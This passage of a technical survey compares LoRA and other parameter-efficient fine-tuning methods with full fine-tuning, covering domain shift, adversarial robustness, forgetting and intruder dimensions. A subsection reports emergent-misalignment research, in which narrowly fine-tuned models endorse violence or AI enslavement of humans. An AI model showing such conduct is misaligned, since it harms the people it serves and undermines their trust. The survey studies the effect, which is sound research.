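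Matching pictures with captions gave a similar result. On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with written descriptions, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 51.7% of the images before fine-tuning. This fell to 29.5% after full fine-tuning and to 43.8% after LoRA. The two fine-tuned models therefore differ by about a point on shifted ImageNet images, but by 11 points on other classification tasks and 14 on captions. A stronger baseline removes most of PEFT's lead under domain shift, but PEFT still retains more of CLIP's original abilities.

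The experiments with DINO show an even larger difference. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues adapted it to six datasets and measured how well its internal representation still separated 100 ImageNet classes. The score before fine-tuning was 87.2%. LoRA here has rank 128:

| Fine-tuned on | New task: full fine-tuning | New task: LoRA | ImageNet afterwards: full fine-tuning | ImageNet afterwards: LoRA |
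|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 98.5% | 36.6% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 37.3% | 85.1% |
| Flowers | 90.2% | 94.8% | 46.2% | 86.6% |
| Food | 85.3% | 87.7% | 46.7% | 80.5% |
| Pets | 84.9% | 92.5% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Textures | 64.3% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

In the ImageNet columns, full fine-tuning lost up to 51 points, while LoRA lost at most 7. The size of that gap warrants caution because full fine-tuning also scored lower than LoRA on every new task.

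Full fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on flowers, pets and textures. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues report one learning rate, 0.005, for all their DINO runs, and it was probably too high for training every weight. A better-tuned baseline would likely have forgotten less.

### Fine-tuning on drawings, paintings and photographs in turn

The models so far started with unusual robustness or broad features and then trained mostly on photographs. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) changed both conditions in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, and PEFT's lead disappeared. They started from an image Transformer trained to classify 14 million labelled images into 21,843 categories. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five PEFT methods: LoRA, bias-only tuning, bottleneck adapters, Compacter (a bottleneck adapter that stores its matrices more compactly) and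 (IA)³, which trains only factors that rescale values inside each layer.

Li and colleagues' study covers six datasets, but only DomainNet tests domain shift. It has 586,575 images in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each style and tested it on the other five. Unlike the CLIP experiments above, theirs used different learning rates for different methods.

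Full fine-tuning had the highest OOD accuracy, at 73% ± 2%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61% ± 5%. The PEFT methods were in between, and Li and colleagues describe OOD accuracy as stable across all methods except linear probing. During training, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy and then levelled off at a lower value. Both then declined slightly, and Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary overfitting.

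These figures are the highest OOD accuracy that each model reached during training. Identifying that peak requires labelled images from the new domain, which practitioners usually lack. Reporting the peak also favours any method whose accuracy later falls, but the decline was slight in the plotted runs, so this probably doesn't change the ranking much.

Oddly, models fine-tuned on real photographs scored only 64% on the other styles, while those fine-tuned on quick drawings scored 72% and those fine-tuned on infographics 73%. Li and colleagues note that photographs are the closest style to the pre-training data. But the test images also differ. A model trained on photographs is tested only on the other five styles, including crude drawings, whereas a model trained on drawings is tested on photographs, which the pre-trained network already represents well. The differences between training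 styles may therefore reflect the difficulty of the remaining images more than the effect of fine-tuning. The comparison between methods doesn't have this problem, because every method went through the same six rounds.

Full fine-tuning probably did so well here in large part because of the starting network. Careless fine-tuning can destroy much of CLIP's unusual effective robustness, but a network trained on labelled categories likely has less of it to lose. Sketches and infographics also differ from most of the starting network's pre-training images, so its features need to change, and linear probing can't change them. This matches Kumar and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning beat linear probing on shifted images when the pre-trained network was weaker.

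But a stronger starting network doesn't guarantee a better result. Hwang and colleagues' benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, fine-tunes models on one shifted version of ImageNet at a time and tests them on the others. The models with the largest pre-training sets lost the most robustness after fine-tuning on small datasets, and they ended up less accurate than models pre-trained on less data. The choice of pre-trained network may matter as much as the choice between PEFT and full fine-tuning.

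### Adversarial inputs

Accuracy under domain shift is a poor guide to how a model copes with deliberate attacks. On the other five datasets, Li and colleagues altered each test image to make the model fail. For an image x with label y, the attack looks for the small change δ that makes the model's error L as large as possible:

x_adv = x + δ, where δ maximises L(x + δ, y) and no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range

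It approximates this in 15 small steps. On Caltech-256, a set of object images in 256 categories, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Longer training did little harm under domain shift.

The ranking of methods also changed. Full fine-tuning, the best method on DomainNet, was among the weaker ones at balancing accuracy with adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues plotted accuracy against adversarial robustness at many stages of training, kept the points that no other point beat on both, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off. LoRA had a larger area than full fine-tuning on four of the five datasets. Bias-only tuning was best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning. Compacter was best on the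 bird species dataset, with 0.15 compared with 0.09 for full fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues offer a small mathematical model to explain why changing more weights should make a network easier to attack, but it has a flaw. Each input has d weak clues to its label, and η measures how informative each clue is. The pre-trained classifier gives every clue a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. They conclude that 99% accuracy requires

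η ≥ 2.33 / √(k + d)

On this formula, a classifier that updates more weights can rely on weaker clues, which an attacker can overturn more easily. But full fine-tuning, where k = d, simply doubles every weight, and that leaves every decision unchanged. It can't lower the required η. The derivation counts a clue with doubled weight as if it were two independent clues. With the correct variance, the requirement becomes

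η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (k + d)

which equals 2.33/√d both with no fine-tuning and with full fine-tuning. The measured trade-offs don't depend on this argument, but they remain without a good explanation of why some PEFT methods resist attacks better.

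## Do adapted language models stay competent outside the training domain?

Some of the first evidence that PEFT helps language models under domain shift dates from 2021. Lester and colleagues trained T5 models on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested them on other question-answering datasets. On TextbookQA, which draws on middle-school science textbooks, prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning by 12.5 points of F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. Full fine-tuning did better on DROP, whose passages also come from Wikipedia.

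Lester and colleagues attribute prompt tuning's advantage to keeping the weights that carry general language understanding fixed, so that the trained prompt holds only the definition of the task. They also found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English language-understanding tasks, at 11 billion parameters but trailed it in smaller models.

A much larger comparison the next year found no such advantage for other PEFT methods. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models, with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD as the in-distribution test and 15 other datasets, including Reddit posts, Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles, as the OOD tests. LoRA, prefix tuning and two kinds of bottleneck adapter all had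 an effective robustness near zero relative to the trend for fully fine-tuned models.

The more robust models were given few or no SQuAD examples. Some answered zero-shot, some used in-context learning (a few worked examples in the prompt, with no weight changes), and some were trained on a small number of examples. Among the GPT models in the last group, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. But the best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, and about the same on the other datasets.

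Models that learned to write out the answer with their existing output layer kept more effective robustness than models given a new output layer to mark where the answer begins and ends in the passage. This fits the account of Kumar and colleagues, in which an untrained classifier causes much of the damage. But PEFT made no noticeable difference for either kind of model.

Awadalla and colleagues did not test prompt tuning, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. They also ran most models only once, although repeated runs of one model varied little. Still, their study covers far more models and datasets, and it casts doubt on whether PEFT is generally more robust in question answering.

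### What models forget while learning code or mathematics

Later studies of language models focus more on retention. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on either programming or mathematics, using two kinds of training for each. Continued pre-training used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction fine-tuning used question-and-answer pairs, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics.

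The study compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. It applied LoRA to every attention and feedforward weight matrix and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. It measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. It measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three tests of general ability, which cover everyday events, ambiguous pronouns and school science.

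| Training | Target score: full fine-tuning | Target score: LoRA, rank 256 | General score: full fine-tuning | General score: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction fine-tuning | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, continued pre-training | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, instruction fine-tuning | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% (rank 256) |

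After training on code, models tuned with LoRA scored 7 to 10 points higher on general ability than fully fine-tuned models. After training on mathematics, the lead was less than one point. The mathematics data came from web pages written largely in ordinary English, which probably explains why training on it harmed general ability so little under either method. Forgetting tended to increase with longer training, and instruction fine-tuning caused more of it than continued pre-training.

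The target and general scores in the table come from different points in training, and one row mixes two ranks, so the table shows that LoRA forgot less but not how much less it learned.

### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

Biderman and colleagues raise the objection that a model that barely changes will forget little but won't learn much either. Answering it requires comparing how LoRA and full fine-tuning score on general tasks when their scores on the target task are equal.

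Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50% on coding and 45% on general ability after full fine-tuning, but 35% and 55% after LoRA. LoRA has forgotten less, but stopping full fine-tuning early would have given the same result if the model still scored 55% on general ability when its coding score reached 35%. If its general score had already dropped to 50% by then, LoRA would offer a better trade-off than early stopping.

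Biderman and colleagues made this comparison by plotting general scores against target scores for models trained for different lengths of time. The outcome depended on the subject:

- In instruction fine-tuning on code, LoRA at rank 256 reached about the same coding score as full fine-tuning and forgot less.
- In continued pre-training on code, LoRA forgot less at any coding score it could reach, but it needed more data. At rank 256 it took 20 billion tokens to score 22.4%, while full fine-tuning scored 21.8% after 4 billion.
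- In continued pre-training on mathematics, the two methods had roughly the same trade-off at low scores. Full fine-tuning then reached much higher scores without further forgetting.
- In instruction fine-tuning on mathematics, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off.

The objection therefore fails for code but largely holds for mathematics. Even for code, LoRA at commonly used lower ranks did not match full fine-tuning's coding scores after instruction training. At rank 64, LoRA scored 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes through the data, 8 percentage points below the best fully fine-tuned model.

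A further experiment on code makes it less likely that LoRA is merely a mild form of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues tested full fine-tuning with each of two standard regularizers: weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention mechanism during training. Both versions learned and forgot about as much as ordinary full fine-tuning, while LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot much less. However, the published trade-off curves vary only the length of training, so full fine-tuning with a low learning rate might also have forgotten less at the same coding score.

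LoRA also preserved more of the variety in the model's answers than full fine-tuning did. When each model wrote 50 solutions to a coding problem, the fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct solutions than the original model, and the LoRA model fell between them. This measure is crude because two programs can differ in their text and still do the same thing.

The tradeoff between learning and retention was sharpest when the training data covered only one subject. On a broad mixture of conversations and language tasks, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, mathematics and general knowledge, even at lower ranks, and it forgot less in longer runs.

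*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA to protect earlier abilities, and reports less forgetting and higher target accuracy than plain LoRA. If that result holds up, some of plain LoRA's forgetting can be avoided without lowering accuracy on the new task.

### Transfer to other subjects in more recent models

Developers now often adapt instruction-tuned models. Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is Too Much?*, studied two of these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained each on GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) or MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, applying LoRA only to the attention matrices. They set LoRA's scaling constant α to twice the rank, partly to avoid "intruder dimensions", which are strong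 new directions that LoRA can add to a weight matrix.

The in-domain results were:

| Model | Trained and tested on | Before training | LoRA, worst to best rank | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | MMLU | 37.0% | 57.2–57.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama | GSM8K | 81.7% | 65.4–71.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama | MedMCQA | 45.5% | 50.8–51.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen | MMLU | 31.2% | 65.5–66.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen | GSM8K | 58.3% | 66.9–75.0% | 71.3% |
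| Qwen | MedMCQA | 11.3% | 21.2–32.1% | 27.7% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning in all six cases with the best rank and in four with the worst. Rathore and colleagues suggest that LoRA restricts how the model can change, which stops it from drifting too far from what it had already learned. The learning rate is another possible reason. They kept it the same throughout and list 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and 0.00005 was at the low end of the range that suited LoRA. That rate may therefore have been too high for full fine-tuning, as it probably was in the DINO experiments with images.

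The cross-domain tests compare LoRA only with the untrained model, so they can't show whether LoRA transfers better than full fine-tuning:

| Trained on | Tested on | Llama: before | Llama: after LoRA | Qwen: before | Qwen: after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | Legal questions | 34.3% | 58.2% | 49.5% | 63.9% |
| MedMCQA | MathQA | 31.2% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 28.4% |
| MedMCQA | GSM8K | 81.7% | 74.4% | 58.3% | 77.5% |
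| GSM8K | MedMCQA | 45.5% | 46.5% | 11.3% | 26.6% |
| GSM8K | Legal questions | 34.3% | 34.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | MathQA | 31.2% | 22.3% | 26.0% | 32.7% |

The same adaptation can help one model and harm another. Qwen improved on every unfamiliar test. After medical training, Llama gained 24 points on legal questions but lost about 10 on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. It lost nearly as much on MathQA after training on GSM8K, even though both datasets consist of mathematics problems.

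Rathore and colleagues take the gains on legal questions as a sign that LoRA learned abstract skills that transfer between subjects, but practice with the answer format could explain much of the gain. The scoring accepts only an exact match with the correct answer, and before training, Qwen scored 11.3% on MedMCQA, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model must often have answered in a form that the scoring rejected. Training on other multiple-choice questions could then raise the legal score without adding legal knowledge. Medical training raised Llama's legal score a lot, while training on GSM8K, which has no answer options, left it almost unchanged.

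### Does the PEFT method or the training data matter more?

In *ShadowPEFT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative to LoRA in which a small second network runs alongside the frozen model and corrects its internal values at each layer. To compare how well PEFT methods transfer, they trained Qwen3 4B on one dataset at a time and tested it on two others, with two worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2 is a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

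| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | LoRA | DoRA | ShadowPEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SQuAD v2 | 68.5% | 36.0% | 31.7% | 38.8% |
| GSM8K | MMLU | 67.5% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| SQuAD v2 | GSM8K | 77.2% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| SQuAD v2 | MMLU | 67.5% | 63.7% | 63.2% | 63.7% |
| MMLU | GSM8K | 77.2% | 87.5% | 86.6% | 87.4% |
| MMLU | SQuAD v2 | 68.5% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 65.9% |

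Training on mathematics roughly halved the SQuAD v2 score, and training on SQuAD v2 roughly halved the mathematics score. The scores before training come from the main experiment, which used different prompts, so small differences mean little, but the prompts are unlikely to explain a fall of more than 30 points. Freezing the original weights therefore didn't protect the model's other abilities in these cases.

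ShadowPEFT's average score on the two unfamiliar tests was 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than LoRA's. Its developers conclude that it preserves generalisation better, but the table doesn't report variation between runs, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance. DoRA did slightly better than LoRA after training on SQuAD v2 and slightly worse after training on the other two datasets, so these results give little reason to prefer either for robustness.

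Training data had a far larger effect. LoRA scored 41.1% on GSM8K after training on SQuAD v2 and 87.5% after training on MMLU, a difference of 46 points.

Oddly, training on GSM8K gave a lower GSM8K score than training on multiple-choice questions about other subjects. In the main results of *ShadowPEFT*, Qwen3 4B with LoRA scored 76.8% on GSM8K after training on it, about 11 points less than after training on MMLU. Rathore and colleagues' models followed the same pattern. Llama scored 74.4% on GSM8K after medical training and at most 71.1% after training on GSM8K. Qwen scored 77.5% after medical training and at most 75.0% after training on GSM8K.

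One possible reason is that training on GSM8K teaches a model to imitate the dataset's written solutions, which may be worse than the reasoning the model already had. Training on multiple-choice questions teaches only the final answer and might not affect that reasoning. But this can't be the full explanation, because SQuAD v2 also has short answers, and training on it badly damaged mathematical ability. Accuracy on the training domain is not always an upper limit for accuracy elsewhere, and a strong instruction-trained model may get worse at the task it is adapted for.

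### Typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases

Inputs can also be unfamiliar in their wording, even when the subject stays the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, studied this in models that summarise articles. They adapted BART, T5 and Mistral-7B with LoRA and altered the test articles in three ways: scrambling letters and deleting words, replacing words with synonyms, and paraphrasing.

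Their analysis suggests why an adapter might make a model more sensitive to such changes. If an alteration changes the input to a weight matrix by ε, the output of the matrix changes by

W₀ε + BAε

The size of the adapter's term, BAε, is at most ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ · ‖ε‖, so a large adapter can amplify a small change in wording. But BAε can also cancel part of W₀ε, so a large adapter doesn't necessarily make the model less stable.

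The proposed remedy, S²R², adds two penalties to LoRA training. One keeps ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ small in two of the attention matrices. The other discourages changes of meaning. It splits the outputs for the original and altered articles into U segments, matches up similar segments, and measures how far the meaning of each has drifted, d_u. The penalty is

(1/U) Σ d_u + (1/β) log Σ exp(β d_u)

The first term is the average drift. The second is close to the largest drift when β is large, so one badly altered segment counts heavily even if the rest of the summary is unchanged. This matters, for example, when the only change to a medical summary is one wrong number.

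The comparison was with R3F and SMART, two older methods that penalise changes across the whole output. A combined instability score gives a weight of 0.8 to changes of meaning, 0.1 to lost summary quality and 0.1 to changes in wording. Lower scores are better:

| Model, training data and test data | R3F | SMART | S²R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained and tested on CNN/DailyMail news | 0.583 | 0.182 | 0.197 |
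| Mistral-7B, trained and tested on PubMed biomedical papers | 0.467 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
| T5, trained and tested on PubMed | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.236 |
| BART, trained on CNN/DailyMail news, tested on PubMed | 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.194 |

When the training and test articles came from the same source, S²R² was about as stable as SMART for BART and Mistral-7B, and far more stable for T5. However, typing errors changed the quality score of T5's summaries by 32% with S²R², compared with 5% with SMART. With BART, S²R² had a clear lead only when both the domain and the wording changed. The Mistral result casts some doubt on the idea that small adapters are more stable, because a measure based on the size of A and B was about eight times smaller for S²R² than for SMART, yet their instability scores were equal.

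Paraphrasing was usually the hardest alteration. For BART on news articles, S²R² kept the change of meaning at about 0.07 for typing errors and synonyms, but the change rose to 0.45 for paraphrases.

These scores mostly compare a model's two summaries with each other, so a model can score well by writing equally poor summaries of both versions. The experiments test ways to make LoRA more stable, but they include no plain LoRA, fully fine-tuned or untrained model as a baseline, so they can't show whether LoRA itself makes a language model more sensitive to wording.

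### Changes in conduct outside the training domain

A fine-tuned model can keep its accuracy and still behave differently on subjects that its fine-tuning data never mentioned. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. They asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example endorsing violence or the enslavement of humans by AI. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

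The assistant's apparent intention seems to matter more than the insecure code itself, because the model did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service changes GPT-4o's weights, so this result alone provides little evidence about adapters. But the same team found a weaker effect in open models adapted with rank-32 LoRA. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced a stronger effect with other narrow datasets, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Their adapted models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while about 99% of answers remained coherent.

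A single rank-1 adapter, the smallest update LoRA allows, could also produce the effect. Full fine-tuning caused it too, so it isn't specific to PEFT. But training very few parameters doesn't confine a change in behaviour to the subject of the training data.

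## Does a smaller or lower-rank update make a model more robust?

The rank-1 adapters that made language models broadly misaligned were small in parameter count but not in effect. When people say that PEFT makes a "small" change to a model, they could mean any of four quantities:

- the number of trainable parameters
- the rank of the weight change
- the size of the weight change, usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries
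- the change in the model's outputs, which also depends on the inputs

Robustness depends on the last of these, and neither a low parameter count nor a low rank puts a limit on it. Suppose a 2 by 2 weight matrix starts as the identity, so that it passes every input through unchanged, and compare two updates:

Δ₁ = [10, 0; 0, 0]  and  Δ₂ = [0.01, 0; 0, 0.01]

Δ₁ has rank 1 but is about 700 times larger than the full-rank Δ₂ (size 10 versus 0.014). Δ₁ changes the output for the input (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (11, 0), while Δ₂ changes every output by 1%. But Δ₁ has no effect on the input (0, 1), so the outputs on a test set of such inputs would not change.

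Rank doesn't fix the parameter count either, because the count also depends on the width of the matrix. This table gives the numbers that LoRA trains for one 768 by 768 matrix and for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as in the attention mechanism of Llama-2-7B:

| Rank | Trained, 768 by 768 | Share of full matrix | Trained, 4,096 by 4,096 | Share of full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 0.3% | 8,192 | 0.05% |
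| 8 | 12,288 | 2.1% | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 98,304 | 16.7% | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| 256 | 393,216 | 66.7% | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| 768 | 1,179,648 | 200% | 6,291,456 | 37.5% |

At rank 256, LoRA trains two-thirds as many parameters as the smaller matrix contains, so it is hardly parameter-efficient. Above rank 384, it trains more parameters than full fine-tuning would.

The chosen rank is also only an upper limit on the rank of the update. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* (Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping) reports that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the rank their users set. Stable rank weights each direction by its squared strength relative to the strongest direction. An update with strengths of 10 and 0.1 in its two directions has rank 2, but its stable rank is (10² + 0.1²) / 10², or 1.0001.

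The size of the update depends mainly on LoRA's scaling constant α, according to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). The survey also cites evidence that LoRA changes a language model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning. That finding describes typical training runs, but LoRA's formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Parameter count and location

Li and colleagues, whose study of adversarial attacks and DomainNet was discussed earlier, tested whether the number or position of the trained parameters explains robustness. They varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20 and how much a bottleneck adapter compresses its input, and they moved the updates between the attention mechanism and the feedforward part of each layer. Robustness did not vary consistently with either the number or the position of the trained parameters.

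This ablation measured the final models' accuracy under attack, which was low in every case and varied little. Differences are hard to detect when every model does badly, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. The ablation also did not directly test domain shift.

Their main adversarial results, which cover the whole of training, show more variation. The scores below measure the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack, and higher is better:

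| Method | Share of parameters trained | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.01% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07% | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Compacter | 0.07% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Bias-only tuning | 0.13% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| LoRA | 1.19% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 2.03% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Neither column rises or falls steadily with the parameter count. Compacter trains the same share of parameters on both datasets, yet it is close to the bottom on CIFAR-10 and at the top on Caltech-256.

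The DomainNet results, which do concern domain shift, don't favour small updates either. The five PEFT methods scored about the same although their parameter counts differed by a factor of almost 30, and the method that trained the most parameters scored best while the one that trained the fewest scored worst. With CLIP, however, LoRA no longer outperformed full fine-tuning at the highest ranks, so the effect of rank seems to depend on the starting model and the data.

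### Intruder dimensions

Two updates of the same size can affect a weight matrix very differently, depending on how they spread the change across directions. Singular value decomposition makes this visible by splitting a matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the input's component along vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ, and produces an output along uᵢ. The u vectors are at right angles to one another, as are the v vectors. The pieces with the largest singular values scale their components of the input the most.

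Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these pieces before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions nearly matched the pre-trained ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest directions resembled none of the originals, and the team named them intruder dimensions. Their counting procedure is:

1. Decompose the original and the fine-tuned matrix.
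2. Take the strongest singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix, usually ten.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each of them and every singular vector of the original.
4. Count a vector as an intruder if its highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. Add up the counts for all the weight matrices in the model.

A vector can differ from all the original ones even though together they span the whole space, because it can be slightly similar to each of them without being very similar to any. In n dimensions, a vector's similarity to the closest of n perpendicular axes can be as low as 1/√n, which is 0.71 for n = 2 but only 0.036 for n = 768.

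Low rank makes intruders more likely because it concentrates the change in fewer directions. In a hypothetical example, the original matrix's largest singular value is 8 and two updates both have size 10. A rank-1 update has strength 10 in a single direction, which can become the strongest in the matrix. An update spread evenly over 400 directions has a strength of only 10/√400 = 0.5 in each, so it can alter the strongest original directions only slightly. By this measure, the lower-rank update is more disruptive when both are the same size.

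The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Shuttleworth and colleagues consistently found intruders at rank 16 and below in RoBERTa, a text model whose matrices are mostly 768 wide. In Llama-2-7B, they found intruders at ranks up to 256, but none in a mathematics model trained at rank 2,048. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had any among their ten strongest directions. When they froze LoRA's matrix A and trained only B, the number of intruders dropped sharply, which suggests that training the two matrices together helps create intruders.

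However, when the count also included weaker directions, Llama-2-7B had about as many intruders after full fine-tuning on code as after LoRA. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between ordinary language and code. The clear contrast between the two methods therefore applies to the strongest directions, and it may not hold throughout the matrix when the new domain is very different.

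### How the claim about forgetting changed

The first version of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, from October 2024, linked intruders to worse performance outside the fine-tuning task. It measured how well RoBERTa still modelled its pre-training text after reaching roughly the same accuracy on a new task. LoRA at rank 1 had intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning, while rank 64 had none and forgot less. Rank 768 also forgot more, which the paper attributed to overfitting. Rank 8 had intruders but forgot less than full fine-tuning, so even in the original results, intruders did not consistently predict which method forgot more.

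In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Shuttleworth and colleagues instead emphasize that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, and that the forgetting it does cause lies largely in the intruder dimensions. In the body of the paper, they add that some choices of learning rate and α still make LoRA forget more.

These statements are compatible, because full fine-tuning can cause forgetting through many small changes that create no intruders. Counting intruders may help to predict which of two LoRA models will forget more, but not whether a LoRA model will forget more than a fully fine-tuned one, which may forget the most without having any intruders.

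The later version also says that LoRA's advantage persists at equal accuracy on the new task. That claim is fair for four of the six RoBERTa tasks, where the accuracies are within about a point of each other. On the other two, both commonsense tests, LoRA at rank 64 scored more than 3 points below full fine-tuning, so some of its advantage there could come from learning less of the new task.

LoRA compared less favourably when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Intruders accumulated, and low-rank LoRA forgot earlier tasks more than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT. In five repeated runs, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and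 0.6 points with LoRA. However, final accuracy averaged 59.5% with LoRA and 64.5% with full fine-tuning. Since the LoRA models forgot almost nothing, their lower final accuracy implies that they learned the tasks less well in the first place.

### Shrinking intruders after training

A link between intruders and forgetting could arise because something else, such as a high learning rate, increases both. To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues took finished LoRA models and rescaled the strongest intruder in each matrix:

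W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) · σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Setting λ = 1 leaves the model as it was, λ = 0.5 halves the intruder and λ = 0 removes it. No further training takes place. These are the results of halving, where "forgetting" is the amount by which fine-tuning had worsened the model's predictions on its pre-training text:

| Model and fine-tuning data | LoRA rank | Relative change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
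|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI (inference between sentences) | 1 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 8 | −0.6% | −19.8% |
| RoBERTa, QQP (duplicate questions) | 1 | −1.6% | −34.1% |
| RoBERTa, QQP | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER (fact checking) | 1 | −0.4% | −11.1% |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 8 | +0.7% | −13.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 64 | −4.4% | −22.3% |
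| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 16 | −0.6% | −24.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 256 | −1.3% | −10.2% |

Forgetting fell in every case, usually with little loss of accuracy. The paper says that halving intruders in RoBERTa always lowers accuracy by less than 2%, but its own figure for MNLI at rank 1 is 2.7%, and the mathematics models at ranks 16 and 64 lost more than that.

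A control experiment strengthens the causal claim. Shrinking a neighbouring pre-trained direction in RoBERTa, instead of an intruder, sharply increased forgetting and lowered task accuracy more than shrinking the intruder did, so the benefit doesn't come from weakening just any strong direction. Enlarging the intruders by half also increased forgetting but left task accuracy almost unchanged.

Still, shrinking an intruder usually shrinks the whole update, which alone could reduce forgetting. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, tried to separate the two explanations. For each weight matrix, they derived a threshold that an update must cross before an intruder appears, and they compared interventions that changed the weights by the same amount. They conclude that the forgetting came from the layers where the update crossed the threshold, not from the update's overall size.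 Full fine-tuning stayed far below the threshold in every layer because it spread its changes widely.

Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82% of layers. A training rule based on these thresholds cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without lowering task performance. If other teams confirm these results, practitioners could limit the strongest directions of an update without changing its nominal rank.

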